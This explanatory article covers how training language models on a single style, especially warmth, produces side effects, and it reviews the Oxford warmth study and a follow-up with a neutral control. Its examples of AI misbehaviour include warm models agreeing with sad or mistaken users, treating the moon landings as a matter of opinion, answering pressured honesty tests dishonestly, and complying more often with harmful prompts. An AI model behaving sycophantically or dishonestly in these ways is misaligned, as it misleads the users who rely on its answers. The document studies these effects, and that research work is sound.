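# Side effects of training a language model on a single style

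## How a style instruction is trained into a model

Developers often train chatbots built on large language models to keep to one style, such as warm, confident or playful, without users having to ask for it. Suppose a company's support chatbot gives correct but cold answers. Its engineers could collect a few thousand old conversations, have another model rewrite each answer in a friendlier tone, and train the chatbot further on the rewritten versions. The chatbot would then be friendly from the first message, but the training might also change other parts of its behavior.

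This training is a style-only fine-tune, which is further training meant to change how a model says things but not what it says. A side effect is a change in a behaviour that the training was not meant to affect. For instance, the support chatbot might have begun to agree with customers who are wrong about their warranty. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users on a help page that choosing a different personality changes how the chatbot communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. That personality is a user setting, not a fine-tune, but the company with the support chatbot also assumes that it can change style without changing substance.

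An example from Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows why the assumption needs testing. To illustrate tone, Lambert gives two answers to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer tells the person to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the panic normal, then suggests a single quick run-through, choosing one or two main points, and rest. The advice also differs (several rehearsals against one), and only the blunt answer promises that the person will be fine. Training a model on thousands of such answers would train it on all of these differences at once.

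### Three routes to a trained style

The company in the example used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the answer more probable given the tokens before it. The tokens that carry the style aren't labeled, so the model learns to imitate everything in the answer, including its greeting, facts, length, degree of certainty, and readiness to correct the customer.

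Context distillation trains a model to follow an instruction without having it in the prompt. Suppose a model answers in the right tone whenever its prompt begins with "be warm and friendly". Sending that line with every message takes extra computation and time, so the developer runs the model with the instruction (the "teacher") and trains a copy without it (the "student") to produce the same answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the method, and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended it to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In the 2022 version, the teacher and student begin with identical weights, so the training signal comes only from the difference between their prompts. In a recent variant from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong et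 al., 2026), the student writes its own answers, and the training compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each token.

Reinforcement learning can train a style without example answers to imitate. The model writes answers, a scorer rates each one for friendliness, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Because the score applies to the whole answer, training also reinforces whatever else the highly rated answers have in common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward for a "Nerdy" manner that also gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins. The metaphors then spread to answers written without the Nerdy instruction.

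Recipes used in practice often combine these methods. *Open Character Training* (2025) publishes a recipe for 11 personas, which are consistent patterns of behaviour that can be described as characters. The researchers write a "constitution" for each persona by hand, train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finish with SFT on texts in which the model reflects on itself.

### What the training objective leaves open

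One line of mathematics states context distillation, and it shows where side effects can enter. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ KL( p₀(· | c, xᵢ) ‖ p_θ(· | xᵢ) )

The prompts in the training set are x₁ to xₙ, the sum runs over all of them, and c is the instruction. The teacher, p₀, is the original model with its weights frozen, and p₀(· | c, xᵢ) is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible answer after reading the instruction and then prompt xᵢ. The student, p_θ, is the model in training, and it reads the prompt alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, over all possible answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, with each answer weighted by the teacher's probability. It is zero if the two agree on every answer and positive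 otherwise.

Suppose the only two possible answers are "Sure thing!" and "Yes." With the instruction, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The student starts at 0.1 and 0.9, a divergence of 1.36. The divergence falls to 0.19 when the student reaches 0.5 and 0.5, and to zero when it matches the teacher. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on a single prompt risks overfitting, which is why the objective averages over many prompts.

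The sum has no term for prompts outside the training set, such as a customer asking whether a home-made repair to a heater is safe. Two models with different weights can match the teacher perfectly on all n prompts, and so both bring the sum to zero, while one calls the repair dangerous and the other calls it a great idea. Which answer a model gives depends on things the formula leaves out, such as the starting weights, the length of training, and the fact that all prompts share the same weights, so that an adjustment made for one prompt shifts the answers to others. The company cannot require all other answers to stay exactly as they were, because it wants the friendly tone, but nothing else, to generalise to them.

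SFT has the same gap. Lambert shows that imitating a fixed teacher's text amounts to minimising this same divergence, up to a constant that the student cannot affect. Reinforcement learning also averages its score only over training prompts.

An experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompts matters. They trained a student to carry out one of four classification tasks when it read a short index such as "[0]", while the teacher read the full instruction. When each index appeared only with its own kind of text in training, the student scored 68% with the right index but still scored 61% on the same texts with the wrong index, where a low score was the goal. It had learned to choose the task from the kind of text and largely ignored the index. After the researchers mixed all kinds of text under every index, the scores were 70% and 16%. A company that creates training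 data by rewriting only its chats with upset customers in a warm style runs a similar risk, because the data doesn't show whether the model should be warm in every conversation or only in those. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) accordingly treats any claim that a student matches its teacher as applying only to a stated set of prompts.

Even a perfect match can bring side effects, since the student copies everything the instruction did to the teacher. Askell and colleagues used polite sample conversations as their prompt, and harmful answers became rarer even though the samples included no refusals. Other shifts are harder to predict. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that the same warm system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) lowered accuracy in mathematics for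 GPT-4o-mini but raised it for a Llama model, probably because the detailed prompt helped the weaker model organise its reasoning. A distilled model therefore needs to be compared with both the original model and the original model under the instruction. If the original model already loses accuracy in mathematics under the instruction, the training only made that loss permanent.

### The behaviours that might change

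A model is accurate if its statements are true, and honest if they agree with what it otherwise treats as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy. Their test first elicits the model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. For example, a model might answer no when asked plainly "Does this supplement cure colds?" but yes when a system prompt casts it as the seller's assistant. That model is being dishonest, whereas one that answers yes both times is merely wrong. Larger models scored higher on accuracy in this benchmark but not on honesty. Worse trivia performance after fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become dishonest.

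Hedging means expressing uncertainty in words, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". A model should hedge when asked how many people lived in Rome in the year 100, but not when asked for the capital of France. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or conveys matches how often it is right. One can test it by asking many questions like "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper, and how sure are you in per cent?" About 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Training for a confident style reduces hedging by design, but it damages calibration only if the lost hedges had indicated which answers were likely to be wrong.

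Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. One way to test for it is to tell a model "I'm fairly sure the answer is B, what do you think?" when the answer is C. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses two sycophancy tests. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question to follow the user's hint, and the other checks whether it judges a personal dispute more kindly when the user tells the story in the first person. Both measure whether the verdict changes, so a model can be friendly and still pass.

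The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which requests those are. Declining "Where can I buy steroids?" is usually the safe response, but declining "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program, is a mistake. Lambert reproduces replies to the steroid question from sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of a fine-tuned Llama model. All five refuse, each in its own style, which gives some support to the separability assumption, though this is only one question and an easy one.

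Some technical terms come up in nearly all of the experiments. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it (MBZUAI, *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning*, 2026). They report changes in percentage points, so a drop from 80% to 72% is a drop of 8 percentage points. Since nobody can read tens of thousands of replies, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

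Judges can be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments and found that two in commercial use repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but favoured answers based on their position. Bias towards longer answers was very small, so it is less of a concern when studying a style that adds words. A judge that scored kind phrases as flattery would be a more serious problem here, because it would record a rise in sycophancy even if the model accepted no more false claims than before.

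### Why style and substance may not come apart

If a real side effect turns up, there are three rival explanations for it, and each would call for a different remedy.

One reason a trained style can have side effects is that styles occur together with other behaviours in human writing. For example, people comforting a friend seldom correct a date the friend gets wrong. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many different characters from its initial training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. On this view, training on a few thousand warm answers brings out the kind of character who would give them, along with that character's other traits.

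*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks inside the model for a link between warmth and compliance with harmful requests. It estimates a direction for each in the model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text). If the two directions were similar, pushing the model towards warmth would also push it towards compliance. They overlapped strongly in Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning, but only weakly in the Mistral and Qwen models, so a shared direction is at best a partial explanation.

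Another possibility is that any fine-tuning disturbs a model, whatever the style. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by ordinary context distillation to play Frozen Lake, a text game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Its score on an unrelated test of instruction-following fell from 67.3% to about 65%. A larger model trained on mathematics lost less than one point. These losses are small, but neither model was being trained on a style. A company that saw such a drop after fine-tuning a model to be friendly would be inclined to blame the friendliness.

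The training text may also contain more than the style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told the rewriting model to preserve every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings. Validation is already a stance towards what the user has said, and a model could easily learn it as agreement. Readers may not even be able to see the extra content. *Imprinting* (2026) trained student models on correct answers to science and mathematics questions, written either by a teacher model that accepts harmful requests or by one that avoids them. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so if the students of the two teachers treat such requests differently, they must have learned the difference from the answers to ordinary questions.

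These explanations lead to different predictions. If fine-tuning itself causes the side effect, a model trained on the same conversations without the style rewrite (a same-data control) should change as much as the warm model does. If the cause is a character that the model learns along with warmth, the same-data control should change less, and a model trained on the same conversations rewritten coldly (an opposite-style control) should not show the same shift. If the validating sentences are the cause, the side effect should shrink when the rewriter leaves them out but keeps the friendly tone. All three causes may operate in one model, in proportions that vary between models, and comparing the friendly chatbot with its predecessor cannot separate them.

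## Warmth: the Oxford experiment on accuracy and sycophancy

The support company could check its friendlier chatbot by asking the old and new versions the same questions. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute made that comparison for five models. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, Nature) reports that the warm models made more mistakes than the originals, and that the difference grew when the user sounded sad. The researchers call a model warm to the extent that its output leads people to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness.

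### Making the models warm

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The researchers removed not-safe-for-work material, used simple text patterns to sort the rest into six types (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else), and drew equally from each type. A sample full of poems might have made the model poetic as well as warm, and one without refusals might have taught it to stop refusing. The final sample had 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 responses.

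GPT-4o then rewrote each response as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written it, under instructions to preserve its meaning, content and factual accuracy. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, which is a weak check. If 2% of the rewrites had altered a fact, about 73 flawed responses would have entered the training data, and a random sample of 50 would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all.

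The team trained 2024 versions of Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used LoRA for the four models with public weights. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds (α/r)·BA to it, training only the matrices B and A. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. The researchers set α to 16 and r to 8, which gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix 65,536 trainable numbers alongside nearly 16.8 million frozen ones.

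The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, was 0.00001. The batch size was 16, and the dropout was 0.1, so training ignored a random tenth of the addition's inputs at each step to discourage memorising. OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts all of GPT-4o's weights and does not show the true learning rate, so the researchers tried different multipliers until warmth grew about as fast as in the other models.

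Training ran for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and the researchers saved copies of each model along the way. They scored each copy's answers to 1,500 new prompts with SocioT Warmth. This measure uses GPT-2, a small older model, to compute how much more probable a text is after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply until epoch 2 and then levelled off, so they used the epoch 2 copy of every model. Human raters also found these copies' answers warmer than those of the original models. Because the researchers chose the copies by warmth, they did not cherry-pick the ones that made the most mistakes.

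### The questions and the scoring

Each model answered 500 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), 500 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common falsehood), 500 from MedQA (cases from medical exams) and all 125 from Disinfo, the part of the MASK benchmark about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. All four sets measure accuracy rather than honesty. The team reworded the exam cases so that, for instance, "a 15-year-old boy" became the user's brother. The models replied in free text of up to 300 tokens.

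GPT-4o also served as the judge. According to the article's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the judge had to accept an answer if any part of it contained the correct information, so friendly padding alone should not have lowered a model's score. On a sample of 235 answers, the judge agreed with two human raters 90% and 86% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 96% of the time. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a difference between warm and original models. Only a judge that graded the warm answers more harshly could have created a difference, and the human-rated sample included answers from both kinds of model.

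Refusals are a less obvious source of error in the comparison. The researchers left them out of the count, except on Disinfo, where refusing to argue for a conspiracy theory was correct. This could skew the results if the warm models attempted hard questions that the originals had declined. Something like this happened with the Llama models. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70b refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version refused only 50. But even if all those extra answers had been wrong, they would have added only about 4 percentage points to that model's medical error rate. GPT-4o also lost accuracy, although its medical refusals hardly changed (40 and 35).

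### How much accuracy the warm models lost

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The relative increase averaged 60.3% and was largest on tasks such as Disinfo, where the original models were seldom wrong.

Some of the new errors are plain falsehoods, and others give a false impression of balance. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), quotes two answers to whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model confirmed that they were and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model stressed that there are "lots of differing opinions" and that some people have doubts.

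Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate the overall effect of warmth training on the odds of a wrong answer (wrong answers divided by right ones), holding the task and the model constant. The coefficient for warmth was 0.4266, which multiplies the odds by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. An error rate of 20% would rise to about 28%, and an error rate of 4% would rise to 6%. The average increase across the data is 7.43 percentage points.

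### One question in four versions

People who ask a chatbot for help often mention how they feel or what they already think. To imitate this, the researchers added a sentence or two to each question without changing the correct answer.

Coughing can't stop a heart attack, but a warm model in the study called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The test has four versions of a question such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The plain version contains only the question. In the sad version, the user first writes something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately", mentions having talked to friends about the topic, and then asks. In the false-belief version, the user asks the question and then claims that coughing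 does stop a heart attack. The fourth version has both the sad opening and the false belief.

The preprint breaks the results down by model and version. These are the average error rates over the five models and the four question sets, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Version of the question | Original models | Warm models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.7% | 25.4% | 6.8 |
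| Sad user | 19.3% | 30.6% | 11.3 |
| False belief | 23.5% | 32.1% | 8.6 |
| Sad user with false belief | 24.2% | 38.9% | 14.7 |

When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate rose by about 5 points, while the original models' rate barely changed. Users' false beliefs misled both. In the article's regression, which adjusts for model and task, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models' when users were sad. This gap narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model, and did not change significantly when they expressed anger, happiness or closeness to the model.

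When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', averaged over all the emotional and social contexts. The difference was 12.1 points when the user also expressed any of the three emotions. Most of the 11-point increase consists of ordinary mistakes, because the preprint reports a difference of 7.6 points in the same regression when the user states no belief. Only the remaining 3.4 points or so depend on the user having said something false. These errors best fit the definition of sycophancy, since the model gets the question right until the user suggests a wrong answer.

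### Where "+10 to +30" comes from

In the article's abstract, the researchers write that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. None of the four task averages reaches 10. The abstract's range fits the breakdown by model and condition, where the differences vary a great deal:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with false belief | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
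| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 | −8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 0.0 |

The first three columns of numbers give the rise in errors in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a minus sign in that column means a lower score. The study also varied anger, happiness, the user's relationship to the model and the stakes, which made 90 combinations of model and condition in total. Errors rose by 10 points or more in about a third of these, nearly all of them for Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The largest rise was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b with a sad and mistaken user. For GPT-4o, the increases ranged from about 2 to 8 points.

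So the abstract's range describes the worse cases, and 7.43 is the better figure for an ordinary question. The earlier table's average of 6.8 differs only because it is a plain mean rather than a regression estimate. The average effect of sadness also combines opposite results. Sadness made the accuracy loss much larger in both Llama models and Qwen-32b, but smaller in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

The press release adds confusion by giving the range, which is in percentage points, as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If the error rate rises by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%, the model makes 50% more mistakes.

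### Emotional messages and models without warmth training

Sadness alone mostly doesn't mislead language models on factual questions, which makes the warm models' trouble with sad users more remarkable. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested three models on questions from six benchmarks, with emotional sentences added before the questions. Accuracy rarely changed much, and on medical questions it stayed almost level even as the wording went from slightly to extremely emotional. This agrees with the Oxford results for the original models.

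The results may be different for advice. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested six commercial models with users who wanted to do something rash, such as quitting a job to write full time on the basis of 500 followers and $75 a month. In one group of conversations, users gave the facts over several turns without emotion, and in another they gave the same facts over the same number of turns but also expressed burnout and desperation. With the emotion added, the models' encouragement rose from 18.6 to 31.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase was significant in five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in Claude Opus 4.8.

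The scale makes this hard to interpret, though. It adds up eight equally weighted items, one of which is "supportive tone". A model that comforted a distressed user more but gave the same advice could gain up to 12.5 points from that item alone, and the whole effect was 12.9 points. A test with fixed correct answers, like the Oxford one, doesn't have this problem.

### Four checks on the explanation

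The Oxford researchers then looked for other reasons why the warm models might have done worse. One was general damage: perhaps the training had simply made the models less capable, or had weakened their safeguards. They ran MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. Scores hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. (GPT-4o's loss of 2.1 points is small, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.)

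Results for individual models suggest more strongly than the averages that lost knowledge did not cause the errors. Mistral-Small lost nothing on MMLU but had the largest loss on plain questions, while Llama-8b had the largest loss on MMLU and almost none on plain questions. If lost knowledge were the cause, one would expect the two losses to go together. Llama-8b's MMLU drop may also be partly a measurement error. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* avoided multiple-choice tests because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format, and the Oxford team scored MMLU by matching text patterns, which could miss correct answers in the wrong format.

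On AdvBench, four of the original models refused at least 95% of the requests, and their warm versions refused nearly as many. Mistral-Small refused only about half, both before and after warm training. These results make it unlikely that a general collapse of safeguards caused the factual errors, but AdvBench's requests are blunt, and blunt requests are the easiest kind to recognise. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* applied the same kind of warm rewriting to four small models and tested them on a different set of 300 harmful prompts. Warm training made two of the four comply more often. A developer therefore can't infer from AdvBench alone that a warm model will refuse other harmful requests.

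Length was another possible explanation, because shorter answers leave less room for the correct information. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original ones 877. When the researchers added length to the regression, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The effect of warmth fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so total length explains very little of it. But part of a warm answer is sympathy, so the part that answers the question probably shrank by more than the total did, and adjusting for total length doesn't account for that.

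In the most important control, the team fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If training on ShareGPT conversations with these settings always reduced accuracy by several points, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

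A direct, concise style could itself improve accuracy, which would weaken that argument by hiding some damage from the fine-tuning. This seems possible because Llama-70b's cold version beat the original by about 4 to 8 points in every condition. If fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 5 points and directness raised it by 5, the cold model would match the original, and the warm model's entire 5-point loss would look like an effect of warmth. Only a control trained on the same conversations without any rewriting can rule this out. The Oxford team didn't train one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* includes this control and disputes that warmth is the main cause.

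The comparison with cold models has smaller gaps as well. Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, had no cold version. GPT-4o's cold version was trained with a lower learning-rate multiplier than its warm one (0.1 against 0.25) because the cold training was unstable at higher settings. The cold and warm texts also differ in content, because GPT-4o made the cold data by removing reassurance and validation of feelings from the warm data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly tone from the effect of those validating sentences. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in other ways.

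For the last check, the researchers gave the original Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o the same instructions for warmth in a system prompt, without any further training. Accuracy fell in some cases, by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief, but the losses were smaller and less consistent than after training.

For Llama-70b, however, the preprint reports that the warm prompt raised accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points on average, while warmth training lowered it by 4.8. So the training didn't simply make the prompt's effect permanent. One reason could be that Llama-70b learned from answers written by GPT-4o, whereas in context distillation it would have learned from its own answers under the warm prompt.

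### Why the standard benchmarks missed it

A developer who ran only MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench would have found little wrong with four of the five warm models. MMLU questions are multiple choice and GSM8K problems have numerical answers, so neither gives a model much occasion to comfort anyone. Neither includes a user who is sad or already committed to a wrong answer. In a free-text reply, a warm model can soften a correction, leave it out, or present a settled fact as opinion.

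The missing emotions are only part of the reason, since most of the warm models also did worse on plain questions. The format probably matters too. The researchers suggest that warmth training changes how a model weighs accuracy against other conversational aims in open-ended settings, but they don't know exactly which task features trigger this. Their tests can't isolate those features because the two kinds of test differed in several ways at once. The free-text questions used a temperature of 0.8 (the setting that controls how random the word choice is), while MMLU and GSM8K used 0.2, and the scoring methods also differed. Asking the MMLU questions again in free text, with and without a sad opening, would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

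### Warmth and honesty in human talk

Ibrahim and colleagues expected the result because people soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting others to keep a relationship pleasant. People also find it harder to be blunt with a struggling friend or a powerful boss. Warm phrasing and this kind of accommodation often appear together in the human text that models learn from, so training for one could bring the other. The researchers also suggest that people who rate a model's answers during its development may reward a warm answer over a correct one, and that warmth training may amplify what the model learned from those ratings.

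The results only partly fit the comparison with human talk. The larger loss of accuracy with sad users matches the example of the struggling friend. But the loss was not significantly larger when users described a close bond with the model or addressed it as a superior giving orders, although people are often least frank in those relationships. The experiment also can't separate the two proposed sources, because all five models had already gone through both kinds of training before it began.

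The researchers think their estimates could be too low or too high for real products. They could be too low because the models were trained on ordinary conversation, while a companionship app might train on far more intimate exchanges. The test questions also had clear answers, unlike most personal advice, and in an early test on personal advice the warm models wrongly affirmed users more often. The estimates could be too high because large developers may use more elaborate training that protects accuracy, and because real users may rarely mention being sad when they ask a factual question. The researchers cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update over sycophancy as a sign that the problem has reached deployed systems, but they don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled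 therapists' replies, though they don't yet know whether that would preserve both qualities.

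## Warmth against a neutral control: the style or the fine-tuning?

The Oxford experiment had no control trained on the conversations in their original wording. Letian Shi and three colleagues trained such a control for *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, published in October 2026. In their experiments, training on the original conversations often did as much damage as training on warm ones. They conclude that warmth is not the root cause of the damage.

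### Three versions of the same conversations

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the Oxford dataset from the same ShareGPT source at about ten times the size. They sorted the conversations into the same six types, drew 2,667 from each, and removed 132 that lacked either a question or an answer. About a sixth of the remaining 15,870 conversations contain phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot".

They made three versions of this dataset. The control keeps ChatGPT's original answers. In the warm version, a model rewrote every answer following the Oxford instructions for warmth. In the adaptive version, the tone is direct for facts, mathematics and code; firm when the user is mistaken; professional for refusals and for medical or legal matters; and warm only for people who want support. For the support company, the control would be a chatbot trained on its old conversations with the correct but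 cold answers unchanged.

The researchers trained three models on each version, using the same settings for all of them. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek variant of Qwen3-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained its variant to reason like its larger R1 model, so the two Qwen models are not fully independent of each other.

The tests came from 11 benchmarks with 6,716 questions in total. In one of them, CounselBench, GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. Llama's rating rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after warm training but fell to 3.25 after training on the untouched answers, so the warm training did make its replies warmer.

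### Subtracting the control

The MASK test of honesty under pressure shows why the control matters. The original Llama scored 0.50, the control 0.34 and the warm model 0.42, which gives two differences:

effect of the fine-tuning = control − original = 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16

effect of warmth = warm − control = 0.42 − 0.34 = +0.08

A developer who had only the original and the warm model would see honesty fall by 8 percentage points and would blame the friendly tone. The control shows that the fine-tuning caused the loss, and warmth seems to have undone half of it. The estimate of warmth's effect is imprecise, because the test has only 125 questions and 8 points amount to 10 of them. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +20 points.

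The same subtraction can also make warmth look worse. BeaverTails is a set of prompts that invite harmful answers, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was safe. The original Llama replied safely to 81% of them, the control to 84% and the warm model to 79%. The warm model's rate is 2 points below the original's but 5 points below the control's. With 700 prompts, the 5-point gap is 35 more unsafe replies, which is unlikely to be chance.

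The next table shows the subtraction for nine of the benchmarks. "Training" is the control's score minus the original model's, and "warmth" is the warm model's score minus the control's, both in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama: training | Llama: warmth | Qwen: training | Qwen: warmth | DeepSeek: training | DeepSeek: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 | +16 | +1 | −4 | −27 | +4 |
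| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | −3 | −6 | +1 | −8 | +7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1 | +3 | −13 | 0 | −2 | +5 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −9 | 0 | −9 | +3 | −3 | +1 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | +8 | +32 | +2 | −26 | +15 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −2 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −14 | +9 |
| BeaverTails (safe replies) | +3 | −5 | −6 | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −10 | +1 |
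| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | −1 | −1 | −12 | −2 | −10 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the untouched conversations lowered 22 of the 27 scores. Compared with that control, adding warmth raised 14 scores, lowered 10 and left 3 unchanged. Half of the increases are in the DeepSeek model, whose scores had fallen the most in the control. For Llama, warmth lowered five of the nine scores, mostly by small amounts. So the data are good evidence that this fine-tuning did damage even without the warmth, but they don't show that warmth is harmless.

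Qwen's 32-point rise on MASK also needs an explanation, since nobody had trained it to be honest. Some MASK questions ask for disinformation, such as a persuasive article claiming that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. If Qwen learned to decline more often from the refusals in its training data, it would contradict itself less often, and its honesty score could rise without any change in how it answers ordinary questions.

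A system prompt may also have made the effect of warmth look smaller. On 10 of the 11 benchmarks, the original Llama's scores in this experiment match its scores under a system prompt that forbids emotional language and supportive comments. If the fine-tuned models had the same prompt, the warm ones were instructed not to be warm. Their high empathy ratings suggest that the prompt did little to reduce their warmth, but it may have had some effect.

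### Less damage from closer training data

Shi and colleagues attribute the control's losses mainly to distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model is trained on and the tasks it is tested on. ShareGPT contains long conversations, while most of the benchmarks consist of single questions with short answers. A model that adapts to the conversations may get worse at answering such questions, an effect researchers call forgetting.

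To test this, they built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the benchmarks. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone that suited the subject. The losses mostly shrank. Llama's GSM8K score had fallen by 14 points after training on untouched ShareGPT answers, but by only 1 after warm training on the new data. On the same benchmark, the DeepSeek model's loss went from 27 points to zero.

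This fits the explanation, but two other differences could also have preserved the scores. About half of the new examples came from the training portions of GSM8K, LogiQA, MedQA and Medical-o1, so the models had practised for those tests. Practice can't be the only reason, because Llama and the DeepSeek model also kept their scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which contributed no examples. Training on the new data also took about 150 steps instead of about 500, which gave the models less opportunity to forget.

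The experiment shows that warm training can do little damage to many abilities. But the researchers didn't train a model on a neutral version of this dataset, so we can't subtract the effect of fine-tuning itself, as we could with the ShareGPT results.

### Evidence that still counts against warmth

The clearest evidence against warmth in these runs is again on MASK. The warm models scored below the adaptive ones in all three cases: 0.27 against 0.42 for Llama, 0.22 against 0.51 for Qwen, and 0.55 against 0.62 for the DeepSeek model. All three warm models also scored below their originals. In the ShareGPT runs, warm again scored below adaptive every time, although the gap for Qwen was only 3 points.

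A uniformly warm tone thus seems worse for this kind of honesty than a tone that varies with the subject. Warmth may make a model more likely to go along with a false claim, or the firm answers in the adaptive data may train it to object. Firmness towards a mistaken user is partly a matter of content as well as tone, as is validation in the warm data. A neutral control would show how much of the gap comes from the warm data and how much from the adaptive data.

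Adaptive tone also has drawbacks. It lowered Llama's programming score by 11 points in the task-aligned runs, and after ShareGPT training all three adaptive models received lower empathy ratings than their originals. A company that wants every reply to sound friendly would not get that from adaptive training.

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so forgetting cannot explain the losses in the prompting experiments. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Compared with the minimal, unemotional prompt, the Oxford instructions for warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. They also lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score from 74% to 58% and its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

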